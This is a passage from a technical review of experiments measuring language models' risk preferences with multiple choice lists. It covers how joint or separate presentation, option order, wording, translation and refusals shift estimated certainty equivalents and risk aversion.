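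Models may look more risk-neutral when they see the whole list because they are drawn to its middle row. The amounts run from 5 to 15 tokens, so that row is 10, which is also the gamble's expected value. A model that sees one row at a time has no middle to be drawn to. A pull toward the middle can't explain the effect of reasoning, so calculation probably plays some part, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the presentation effect is due to calculation. A list from 8 to 18 tokens would help separate the two explanations, because its middle is 13 and a model that calculates would still switch around 10.

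Freeman and colleagues also found that people gambled more when they saw a list, but they attributed this to the random draw of one row for payment. The token prompt has no such draw.

### Four models of 2026

Mikaelson and colleagues gave the larger set of variations to four current models. They left out the comparison of reasoning with direct answers because reasoning can't be switched off in several of these models, and they ran each model at its provider's default setting. The figures below are in tokens, and larger figures mean less stable answers.

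| What varies | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint or separate presentation | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Added sentence | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Wording | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Reply format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |
| Nothing (repeated draws) | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |

Claude Opus 5 has the largest number on every line of the table, which by the paper's own definitions makes it the least stable of the four models. The accompanying text, however, calls it "substantially more stable than the other models". The mistake seems to be confined to that sentence, because the paper later describes the other three models as nearly perfectly stable.

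For those three, a researcher would get practically the same certainty equivalent from any version of the prompt. The zeros for wording and added sentences are a little weaker as evidence than they look, because they cover only the 80% of versions with the least variation. A few other versions could have shifted the answers without appearing in the table. The gamble is also very easy. Its expected value is half of 20, and a model that works this out will give the same ten answers in any format, though its answer in the tied row may vary. A gamble with a 37% chance of 83 tokens and a 63% chance of 12 would be a harder test of stability.

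Opus 5's certainty equivalent differed most, by almost one and a half tokens, between seeing the rows together and seeing them separately. A change in how it chose in the tied row can account for at most one token, so its choices must have changed in at least one other row, where one option has the higher expected value. Its other differences are all below one token, which makes them harder to interpret. A model that always took the first option in the tied row and was otherwise consistent would have a difference of one token for option order, and Opus 5's is 0.950. But Opus 5's score of 9.10 in the companion experiment suggests that it also took a sure 9 tokens fairly often, so the tie is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

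### Choosing between the two presentations

Showing all the rows at once takes far fewer prompts than showing them one at a time. Fifty passes through the token list take 50 prompts if the rows are together and 550 if they are separate. Ross and colleagues needed 5,600 prompts per model for their 56 gambles, and would have needed 39,200 if each prompt had contained only one sure amount.

A full list also makes it obvious what changes between rows. A model that sees sure amounts of 9, 10 and 11 together can find the point where the sure amount becomes better than the gamble, whereas a model that sees a single row has to judge it from scratch. This helps if the aim is to find out what a model chooses when it understands the question well, but it is a drawback if the aim is to learn how the model will treat decisions that arrive one at a time, as most will. For example, people who ask an assistant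 whether to accept a settlement or go to court usually describe only one settlement.

Mikaelson and colleagues used separate prompts in the rest of their work so that a model couldn't use the range of amounts as a reference point. In one experiment they reused Ross and colleagues' prompt almost word for word, but with one sure amount per prompt instead of seven. Separate prompts also stop a model from using its earlier answers. When a model answers every row in one reply, it may write "reject" after six rejections just to continue the pattern, and the resulting single switch looks like a firm preference.

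Random answers are easier to recognise with separate prompts. A model that chooses at random takes the sure amount about half the time in every row, so its curve is flat and has no meaningful crossing. Random answers to Jia and colleagues' lists, by contrast, gave believable estimates.

However, the logistic formula produces a smooth curve for almost any shares, even ones that rise, fall and rise again, so a researcher has to check the shares first. In their final analysis, Mikaelson and colleagues discard a set of answers if the share of sure choices drops by more than five percentage points from one row to the next and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. They also discard it if the crossing lies at the end of the list or if the model picks an option that is plainly worse. Across seven model families, 16 of 147 sets from older models failed these checks, compared with 6 of 147 from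 their successors. In one comparison, the certainty equivalent of the small model Qwen3-8B appeared to shift by more than four tokens, the largest change in the experiment, but this estimate meant little because the model's share of sure choices did not rise steadily with the sure amount.

The token list has no row with a plainly right answer to serve as a check, because its sure amounts run from 5 to 15 and the gamble can pay 0 or 20. Even a model that took the sure amount in every row might just be very cautious. Adding rows with sure amounts of 0 and 20 would fix this with little extra work.

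Joint presentation can also reveal confusion, as long as the model has to answer every row. Seven of Ross and colleagues' nine models failed because of such confusion. Each reply is a complete list, so a researcher can count how many replies switch back and forth, just as with people. Separate prompts give only the average for each row. If a model takes a sure 9 tokens in 60% of its replies and a sure 10 in 70%, a researcher can't tell from those rates how often it would have taken the 9 and refused the 10 in the same conversation.

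The joint version is the closer match for comparing models with people who filled in a printed list, while the separate version is better for predicting one-off decisions. Running both takes only slightly more computation than running the separate version alone, and the gap between their results shows how much the presentation affects a model's choices. On this gamble, the gap was zero for Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, so the joint version would have been enough for them. For Claude Opus 5 it was 1.46 tokens, not much less than the 1.72-token difference between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1.

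## How an option's position changes the choice

In the token gamble, the order of the two options in the prompt made no difference to three of the four 2026 models, but it moved Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalent by almost one token. The option scores show how such a shift arises. The economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster studied these scores in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, whose July 2026 version covers twelve models. They made each model answer with a single token of text and, where they could, recorded the scores behind that answer.

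### A draw from the option scores as a noisy choice

Economists often describe noisy choice with a random-utility model. Every option has a fixed utility, chance adds a random amount to each, and the person takes the option with the highest total. For a language model, the option score takes the place of the fixed utility:

total for an option = option score + temperature × random number

Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule gives the same answer probabilities as the software's actual procedure, provided the random numbers follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right. With two options the proof is short. Suppose A leads by g in score, the temperature is τ, and A's random number is e. B loses whenever its own random number is below e + g/τ, and under a Gumbel distribution the chance of that is

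exp(−exp(−(e + g/τ)))

Averaging over all values of e, each weighted by its likelihood, gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/τ))

The software turns a lead of g into a probability in this way when no third token is likely to be chosen, so temperature sets the size of the noise.

Economists have to infer people's utilities from their choices, but they can read an open model's scores directly. The proof works for any scores, however, so experiments are needed to determine whether a model's scores reflect preferences. A model that added five points to whichever option came first would still fit the formula perfectly. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020), a theoretical paper on noisy choice, separates bias from utility and noise, and gets the standard formula only when there is no prior bias between the options.

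### Portfolios and six tests

Buchanan and Foster ask the model to choose between two investment portfolios with different expected returns (2% to 18%) and standard deviations (10% to 55%), which measure how widely the returns spread. The prompt ends with "I choose Option", so the model's next token is its answer. Each pair gets its own prompt, then a second one with the portfolios swapped between A and B.

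Seven of the models are open and five are closed. All of them answered without reasoning first, and several, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024. They took six tests, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Test | What a perfect score requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | All the probability goes to the permitted letters |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk is always the more likely choice |
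| Transitivity | A model that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z |
| Continuity | As a portfolio improves gradually from worse than another to better, the choice passes through 50% |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely choices |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged |

All twelve models scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The other results varied, as did the estimates of risk aversion (β), which a formula further down explains:

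| Model | Completeness | Transitivity | Reflexivity | Independence | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.000 | 0.957 | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.000 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.996 | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
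| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.758 | 1.000 | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.970 | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.964 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

The models mostly ranked the portfolios consistently. Nearly all the low scores are in the last two tests, which change only how the prompt presents the options.

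### Two identical portfolios

In the reflexivity test, A and B have the same return and the same standard deviation. If the model only ever answers A or B, its score is

1 − |P(A) − P(B)|

which is twice the probability of the less likely letter. For Llama 3.1 8B, the less likely letter received about 42% on average, which is close to an even split. For Ministral 3 it received about 4%, and for seven of the twelve models less than 1%. Every open model except Gemma 4 favoured the first option.

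A low score does no harm on its own. Someone who always picks the left one of two identical coins would score zero and lose nothing. The test matters because it isolates the effect of position, which may also influence choices between portfolios that differ.

### A third portfolio that nobody should want

The last test starts with two portfolios, A and B, and adds a third with a lower return and a higher risk than either. A model should rarely choose the third. If it chose A 60% of the time and B 40% before the addition, the ratio between them should stay at 1.5 to 1 afterward. So if it chooses the third portfolio 2% of the time, A and B should split the remaining 98% in that ratio. The psychologist Duncan Luce proposed this rule in 1959, and Daniel McFadden later proved that only Gumbel noise produces it, according to *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014).

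Within a single prompt, the formula for drawing a token guarantees the rule. Buchanan and Foster compare two prompts, where nothing guarantees it, because the extra line of text can change every score. If D is the change in the logarithm of the odds, the score is

2 / (1 + exp(|D|))

A score of 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of three, enough to turn an even split into 75 to 25. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means they changed by a factor of about 15.

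In Buchanan and Foster's table, the correlation between the results of this test and those for identical portfolios is only about 0.24 across the twelve models, which gives little support to their claim that the two vary closely. Gemma 2 splits identical portfolios fairly evenly but reacts strongly to a third option, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite does the opposite.

The score also tends to be lower for models with stronger preferences. Multiplying all of a model's option scores by four leaves its rankings unchanged but quadruples D. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B toward the same risk attitude, with target scores on scales of 1, 2 and 4, and the copies scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50 respectively. A low score therefore shows that the strength of a preference depends on the other options in the prompt, but it doesn't show that the model would choose differently. This dependence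 is still a reason for caution with joint presentation, where each pair of options appears among many others.

### The estimates of risk aversion

For a portfolio with expected return m and standard deviation s, both in percent, Buchanan and Foster assume the value

V = m − β(m² + s²)

A chooser with β = 0 considers only the expected return, and a larger β penalizes spread more. The difference in score between two portfolios is k times the difference in V, where k measures how strongly the content affects the scores.

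All twelve estimates of β are above zero, so all the models are risk-averse by this measure, but they differ enough to change decisions. A portfolio with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 15% is as good as one with a 12% return and a standard deviation of 35% when β = 7/1,119, or about 0.0063. By the table's estimates, GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 would take the safer portfolio and the other eight the riskier one. Not all the estimates are robust, though. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.009 to 0.0002 when the same portfolios appeared in a more compact layout.

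Buchanan and Foster remove the effect of position by comparing the two orders. Suppose option A, which is always listed first, leads by 3 points in one order and by 1 point after the portfolios are swapped. Half the sum of the two leads, 2 points, is the bonus for being first. Half the difference, 1 point, is the advantage of the portfolio that was originally first. The open models' scores on every test except completeness and reflexivity are calculated from leads corrected in this way. Their near-perfect consistency was therefore measured on averages over the two orders, not on answers to single prompts.

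Buchanan and Foster had no option scores for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, so they used repeated sampling. They asked each model to choose between the options in 400 pairs, 20 times in each order, which gave 16,000 answers per model. They then found the k and β that made those answers most likely, using a formula that included a constant for any general preference for A. For Gemini, they could read the probabilities of the first token in the tests, but they also estimated β from 20 draws per prompt.

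Twenty draws give only a rough estimate of how often a model picks each answer when it strongly favors one. A model with a 1% chance of answering B would answer A all 20 times in 82% of cases. A model with no position bias would score only about 0.82 for identical portfolios, because 20 fair draws rarely split evenly. The OpenAI and Anthropic models scored between 0 and 0.07, which is far too low for chance to explain.

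### Where position decides the answer

Buchanan and Foster write in their main text that position matters only when the portfolios are identical, and so has no economic consequence. The results in their appendix contradict this. For each of the seven open models, they counted the pairs for which the model favoured the same position in both orders, which means that position rather than content determined its answer. This happened in none of the 1,260 cases where one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk, in 14% of cases where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% of cases where the two portfolios were about equally good by the model's own estimated standards.

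The table adds the average bonus for the first option and converts it into percentage points of expected return, by dividing it by k:

| Model | Bonus in score points | k | Bonus in points of return | Position decides, trade-off | Position decides, equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 1.38 | 0.63 | 2.2 | 16% | 39% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 20% | 53% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.57 | 1.48 | −0.4 | 4% | 36% |
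| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.10 | 3.9 | 9% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 0.25 | 2.9 | 18% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.04 | 4.5 | 14% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.16 | 3.6 | 15% | 59% |

Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split between identical portfolios, yet listing a portfolio first affects its choice as much as adding 4.5 percentage points of return, the largest such effect of any model here. Being first adds little to a portfolio's score, but the model's scores also hardly respond to the portfolios' content. Gemma 4 had the worst reflexivity score, but position decided only 4% of its real trade-offs because its scores respond so strongly to content.

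A model's bonus varies with the pairs of portfolios it is shown. Qwen3 14B's bonus averages 1.4 points in this table, but its reflexivity score implies an average lead of more than 7 points when the portfolios are identical. Qwen3 8B's bonus was 0.3 points on the pairs that Buchanan and Foster selected for their estimates, but about −1.0 on pairs drawn at random, where the model favoured the second option.

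### One list, two switching rows

These results have a direct consequence for choice lists. Suppose that in every row

lead of the first option = k × (utility of the first − utility of the second) + b

where b is the bonus for being first. Suppose also that the risky option gains 0.5 points on the safe one with each row, and that without a bonus the model would be indifferent halfway between rows 5 and 6. It would then switch at row 6. With b = 1, the risky option gets an extra point when it comes first and loses a point when the safe option does:

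| Row | Risky option's lead without a bonus | Lead with risky first | Lead with safe first | Average share of risky answers, temperature 0 | Same, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.25 | −1.25 | −3.25 | 0% | 13% |
| 2 | −1.75 | −0.75 | −2.75 | 0% | 19% |
| 3 | −1.25 | −0.25 | −2.25 | 0% | 27% |
| 4 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1.75 | 50% | 36% |
| 5 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 | 50% | 45% |
| 6 | 0.25 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 50% | 55% |
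| 7 | 0.75 | 1.75 | −0.25 | 50% | 64% |
| 8 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 100% | 73% |
| 9 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.75 | 100% | 81% |
| 10 | 2.25 | 3.25 | 1.25 | 100% | 87% |

The model switches at row 4 when the risky option comes first and at row 8 when the safe option comes first. The shift in each direction is b divided by the gain per row, here 1/0.5, or two rows. On the Holt–Laury list, a switch at row 4 implies σ between −0.49 and −0.15, and a switch at row 8 implies σ between 0.68 and 0.97. A researcher who used only one order could call the model risk-seeking if the risky option came first, or strongly risk-averse if the safe option did.

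Counterbalancing corrects the estimate. At a temperature of 0, the average share of risky answers is 50% in rows 4 to 7, and the model would be indifferent at the middle of those rows without a bonus. At a temperature of 1, the average rises steadily and crosses 50% at the same point.

### What the average can hide

The estimate is centred only if the bonus is the same size whichever option comes first. If b is 1.5 when the risky option comes first and 0.5 when the safe one does, the model switches at rows 3 and 7, and the midpoint is row 5 instead of row 6. A researcher could not detect this error from the answers, because the two orders produce two numbers per row, and any two numbers can be split into a preference and a symmetric bonus.

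The list also has to be long enough. With a bonus of 3 points, the switch shifts by six rows each way. A model that would otherwise switch at row 5, 6 or 7 of this ten-row list takes the first option in every row, whichever option that is. Each order then gives a corner answer, and averaging the two orders gives 50% in every row. The researcher cannot locate the switch, even though the model's scores still change with every improvement in the risky option.

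An average of 50% across both orders is also ambiguous. It can come from a model that chooses at random, or from one that always picks the same position and so takes the risky option in only one of the orders. *Utility Engineering* (2025) treats the second pattern as a sign of indifference and gives GPT-4o as an example. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car. On this reading, GPT-4o answers "A" when it has no strong preference but has to name a letter.

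GPT-4o's answers in the example depended on the sums, but indifference is only one explanation for the two As. In the table above, the model prefers the safe option in rows 4 and 5 and the risky one in rows 6 and 7, but it takes the first option in all four because the bonus outweighs the preference. If GPT-4o also answered A twice for $4,000 or the car, it could not be exactly indifferent in both cases unless an extra $1,000 made no difference to its preference. Its answers for intermediate sums contradict each other when the order changes, and averaging them makes the contradiction look like a tie.

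Researchers should therefore report the results for each order along with the average. They could also let the model say it has no preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models the answers "equal preference" and "depends" in questions about values, and the models chose one of these between 48% and 100% of the time. A forced choice between A and B would have hidden this. However, adding a third answer may change the odds between the other two, as Buchanan and Foster's third portfolio did.

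### Position and letters in other multiple-choice questions

Researchers have found that an option's position also changes models' answers on ordinary knowledge tests. Ok, Park and Lee (2026) report in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* that work from 2024 linked this effect to a preference for certain letters and to uncertainty between the leading answers. They measured both in 41 open models on 12 tests, rotating the options so that each one appeared once in every place. The share of questions on which a model changed its answer fell steeply as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95). Changes were also concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities, much as position affected Buchanan and Foster's models most when the portfolios were about equally good.

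Ok and colleagues also tested a correction that combines a model's scores from one order and its reverse. With two options, this cancels any fixed preference for a letter. With four, reversing the order swaps A with D and B with C, so a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones remains. On tests with at least three options, the correction raised accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions on which a model chose the same wrong option in every order rose by 6.2 points. Most rows of a choice list have no right answer, so researchers can't use them to check whether the correction has made a model more accurate or only more consistent.

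Larger models are less sensitive to position when a question has a right answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answers in MMLU, a broad knowledge test, to each of the four positions. Without examples or reasoning, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced DeepSeek-V4's gap to 1.5 points but left GPT-5.2's at 3.6. In Chinese, GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points even with reasoning. DeepSeek models in their full reasoning mode were almost unaffected by position.

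Reasoning did not help in the same way with portfolios. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small open models to explain themselves first, the bonus for the first option rose from 0.2 to 2.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.4 to 1.5 for Ministral 3 and from 0.7 to 2.1 for Gemma 2. For Qwen3 8B, it fell from 0.3 to −1.1. The scores also responded more strongly to content, but the bonus grew by more. One possible reason is that a trade-off between risk and return, unlike a knowledge question, has no single correct answer for reasoning to find. The difference may also come from the models, since these four are much smaller than GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4.

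Swapping the options does not show whether a model prefers the first position or the letter A. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that chose D for 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as expected by chance. D was always the last option, so a preference for either the last position or the letter D could explain the result. To separate the two, a researcher has to move the letters as well, for example by labelling the first option B. Buchanan and Foster tried randomly chosen labels and found no meaningful difference, which suggests that position mattered more than the letter in their experiment.

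Removing the letters is not a safe solution. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) asked models to write multiple-choice questions. Llama models tended to make A the correct answer, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tended to make it B. Without letters, the correct answer moved toward the first position across models.

Some recent experiments account for position in their design or analysis. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. They randomised the order of the tasks and estimated the effect of position separately, finding it was large in several models. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) presented every pair equally often in both orders and drew the label letters at random. A choice list could balance order and labels systematically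 with four versions, one for each combination of option order and assignment of the letters A and B.

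## Reordered, reworded and translated gambles

Swapping the two options doesn't change a gamble, and rephrasing or translating the question should matter just as little. Researchers have tested rephrasing and translation, along with changes that alter more than the wording. The results matter for choice lists because a researcher has to choose an option order, a phrasing and a language for every row.

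### Three pairs of gambles, 324 questions

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 language models and 360 people in the United States the same three pairs of gambles:

| Pair | First gamble | Second gamble | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
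| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

A second version of each pair turns the gains into losses, so the second pair becomes a choice between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500. The model sees either the odds or a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs drawn at random from those odds. With four histories of each length, this makes 54 questions. Each one appears in both option orders and with three reply instructions: give only the answer, add one sentence of explanation, or add a brief mathematical explanation. Every model answered each of the resulting 324 questions ten times at a temperature of 1.

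Six of the 20 models are intermediate training stages of one open family, Olmo 3, so the sample is less varied than 20 unrelated models would be.

### How the consistency scores work

For each question, Ge and colleagues calculate p, the share of replies that choose a given gamble. Order consistency is then

1 − average of |p when that gamble comes first − p when it comes second|

A model that always answered "A" would score 0. The score for explanations is calculated the same way, from the largest gap between the three reply instructions.

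As in Buchanan and Foster's test with identical portfolios, chance lowers these scores for indecisive models. Even with no order effect, a model that tossed a coin for every reply would score about 0.82, while one that always chose the same gamble would score 1. The paper reports that collecting 50 replies per question instead of ten made little difference to its conclusions.

The score for gains and losses needs more care:

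1 − average of |p for gains − (1 − p for losses)|

In the second pair, a cautious person might take the certain gain of 3,500 and accept the certain loss of 3,500. Then p is 1 for the certain option both times, and the person gets the lowest possible score. Someone who takes the certain gain but gambles to avoid the certain loss gets a perfect score, as does someone who maximises expected value. The formula therefore gives high scores to choices that reverse when gains become losses, and it counts avoiding risk throughout as inconsistent. Since people often avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses, a high score doesn't mean that they ignored the difference between gains and losses.

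### Reasoning models, conversational models and people

The models fell into two groups. The commercial reasoning models were GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The commercial conversational models were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Here is how these seven compare with people:

| | Reasoning models | Conversational models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a maximiser of expected value | 0.86 to 1 | below 0.5 | 0.14 |
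| Effect of option order | almost none | strong | weak |
| Effect of gains or losses, by the formula above | weak | strong | weak |
| Effect of the explanation request | mostly weak | strong | not fully tested |
| Shift when a history replaces the odds | moderately away from the maximiser | far away from the maximiser | toward the maximiser |

Neither group of models answered very similarly to people. Of the seven models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with the human answers, at 0.42. People's weak order effect is also not quite comparable with a model's, because Ge and colleagues treat all 360 people as one population. If some people favoured the first option and others the second, these preferences would cancel out in the average.

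The open models divided in the same way, according to whether they had been trained in mathematical reasoning. The division also remained when the researchers tested eight models with prompts that opened with "You will be provided with", "Here are" or "Please consider". The answers of different reasoning models had an average correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.31 between reasoning and conversational models.

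Asking for an explanation had a less predictable effect. Most conversational models moved closer to the maximiser when asked to add one sentence of explanation, but moved back somewhat when asked for mathematics. Claude Haiku 4.5 was closest to the maximiser with no explanation. Models were asked for the letter "plus" an explanation, so a conversational model may well have written its choice first. If so, the explanation could not have influenced the choice, though the request for one could have. In their token experiment, by contrast, Mikaelson and colleagues asked older models to explain their thinking before answering, which made them more risk-neutral.

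### Stable answers with unstable curvature

Three pairs are enough to detect an order effect, but they provide very little information about curvature. Like Tanaka and colleagues, Ge and colleagues use σ for the whole exponent, so the figures below are converted. For questions with stated odds, their main table gives GPT-5.1 a σ of 0.13 and a probability weighting α of 0.81. The 95% interval for that σ is −0.35 to −0.28, which does not contain the estimate.

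The contradiction arises because very different parameters fit the same answers. A σ of 0.13 with an α of 0.81, a σ of −0.33 with an α of 1.16, and exact risk neutrality all predict the choice with the higher expected value in each of the six questions. The fitting software can return any of these, depending on its starting values and on small variations in the data.

The human estimate is even less certain. The paper's main formula gives people a σ of 0.13, with an interval from −2.59 to 0.68. The standard formula with a loss aversion parameter gives a σ of 0.96 for the same answers, which would make people strongly risk-averse. Both formulas fit about equally well. Ge and colleagues advise against reading the parameters as precise estimates.

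If a model chooses between a single pair of gambles, a fall from 70% to 50% in the share of safe answers shows that the change in format had an effect, but not whether that effect is worth 1 or 1,000 units of payoff. A choice list avoids much of this problem because one option improves in small steps, so the row where the model switches shows how far the change in format has moved its answer.

### Which of these changes apply to a choice list

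Option order, wording and the request for an explanation can be varied in the same way in a multiple choice list, since each row is a pair of gambles with an instruction. Turning gains into losses applies only to lists that include losses. It changes the gamble as well as the phrasing, so a risk-averse model need not give mirrored answers.

The lists described so far all state their odds rather than show a history of payoffs. Choosing from a history is also a different problem from choosing from odds. In the first pair, the second gamble has the lower expected value, but it has the higher average in about 46% of random histories of 20 payoffs. A model that averages each history correctly will therefore often choose differently than it does from the odds. The averages usually differ by much more than the expected values, which are only 0.36 apart, and this may be why people came closer to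 the maximiser when they saw histories.

Because the experiment used separate pairs, it also cannot show what happens when a researcher reverses the rows of a list or puts them all in one prompt. Claude Opus 5, for example, was affected more by whether presentation was joint or separate in the token experiment than by option order.

### The same lotteries in English and Chinese

Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, tested translation with two older models, GPT-4o and o1-mini. They started from lottery answers that earlier surveys had collected from 64 people in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 145 in Nanjing and 101 taxi drivers in Dhaka.

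In Nanjing, the questions were the ten Holt–Laury rows with their original payoffs. In Dhaka, they were ten rows with the same probabilities but different payoffs. In Sydney and Hong Kong, each of nine questions offered a choice between a gamble and a fixed amount, and these questions do not form a single ordered list.

For each person, the prompt told the model to play a survey respondent of that age, sex, education, income and city, compare the expected values of the options, and reply with only its choice. The model could see its earlier answers in the same survey. Song and colleagues ran every question three times and kept the majority answer, which exaggerates small shifts. If a change of language raises the share of safe replies from 45% to 55%, the share of majority answers that are safe rises from about 43% to 57%.

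With English prompts, GPT-4o was more risk-averse than the people it was imitating in all four cities. In Sydney its σ was 1.387, compared with 0.420 for people, and in Dhaka it was 0.825 compared with 0.310. The figures for o1-mini were 0.641 and 0.802. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, the researchers also translated the prompt into Chinese:

| City and model | σ, people | σ, English prompt | σ, Chinese prompt |
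|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, GPT-4o | 0.765 | 1.620 | 1.654 |
| Hong Kong, o1-mini | 0.765 | 0.509 | 0.390 |
| Nanjing, GPT-4o | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.951 |
| Nanjing, o1-mini | 0.130 | 0.229 | 0.250 |

The Chinese prompt gave results further from the human data than the English prompt did in all four rows, even though the surveys in these two cities were not in English. But only one of the four shifts is large. The human σ in Nanjing corresponds to four safe choices on the Holt–Laury list. GPT-4o's σ corresponds to five in English and seven in Chinese, while o1-mini's corresponds to five in both languages.

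The Hong Kong results are easier to compare as certainty equivalents. For an even chance of 2,000 or 50, one of the gambles in that survey, the σ for people implies a certainty equivalent of about 466. For GPT-4o it is about 131 in English and 127 in Chinese, a difference that is tiny compared with the gap between the model and people. For o1-mini it is about 663 in English and 757 in Chinese, so this model was less risk-averse than people, especially in Chinese.

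Song and colleagues suggest that the models understand Chinese linguistic and cultural cues poorly because they were trained mainly on English text. Their experiment doesn't test this. It uses only one Chinese translation of the prompt, so an awkward phrase in that translation could have the same effect as the language itself. Several independent translations would show how much the answers vary from one Chinese wording to another.

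Position bias is another possible explanation. The safer gamble was on the left in Nanjing, while in Hong Kong the safer option, a fixed amount, was on the right. If the left-hand option came first in the prompt and a model favoured the first option more strongly in Chinese, the model would look more cautious in Nanjing and less cautious in Hong Kong. The σ of o1-mini moved in those directions. GPT-4o's large shift in Nanjing also fits, but its small shift in Hong Kong does not. The explanation is plausible because Li and colleagues found a much larger position effect in Chinese than in English for GPT-5.2 on knowledge questions. Swapping the options would have tested it, but Song and colleagues don't describe doing so.

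The experiment also measures how well a model imitates particular people. A larger gap in Chinese means a worse imitation. Translation might affect the model's choices quite differently when it has no assigned character.

### When one option order produces refusals

In the experiments above, changing the format changed which option a model chose. For Claude Opus 5.5, it also changed whether the model answered at all. Mikaelson and colleagues asked this model a question about its own autonomy. It could choose to make a fixed number of decisions out of every 100 without human review, or take a gamble with an even chance of 80 or 10 such decisions. The model refused to answer in 89% of calls when the gamble came first and in 1% when the sure option came first.

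Refusals were also common elsewhere, affecting 70% of calls in scenarios about AI systems and 33% in scenarios about human affairs such as medicine or farming. Even in gambles without a story, the rate reached 33% for some combinations of payoffs. Claude Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 calls on the same prompts. The refusals came from a safety filter that returned a code but no reason, so the researchers could not investigate the cause.

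A tempting response is to drop the refusals and analyse the remaining answers. To see what this does, take the row in which the sure option is 45 decisions, equal to the gamble's expected value. Suppose the model would choose the gamble in 70% of replies when it comes first and 30% when it comes second. With 100 calls in each order and the reported refusal rates, the numbers would be:

| | Gamble first | Sure option first | Both orders together |
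|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles if the model answered every call | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Gambles among the answers that remain | 8 of 11 | 30 of 99 | 38 of 110 (35%) |

The model is risk-neutral on average, but it looks risk-averse once refusals are excluded, because 90% of the remaining answers come from one option order and the orders are no longer balanced. The same imbalance can bias the estimate from a whole list. If the certainty equivalent is 50 with the gamble first and 40 with the sure option first, the balanced estimate is 45, but the pooled estimate falls to about 41 when 90% of the remaining answers come from lists with the sure option first.

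Researchers can correct this part of the problem by calculating the share in each order separately and then averaging the two. In the example, that gives 52%, which is a rough figure because one of the two shares is based on 11 answers. Researchers could also resend refused prompts until they had equal numbers of answers, which would take about nine calls per answer when the gamble comes first.

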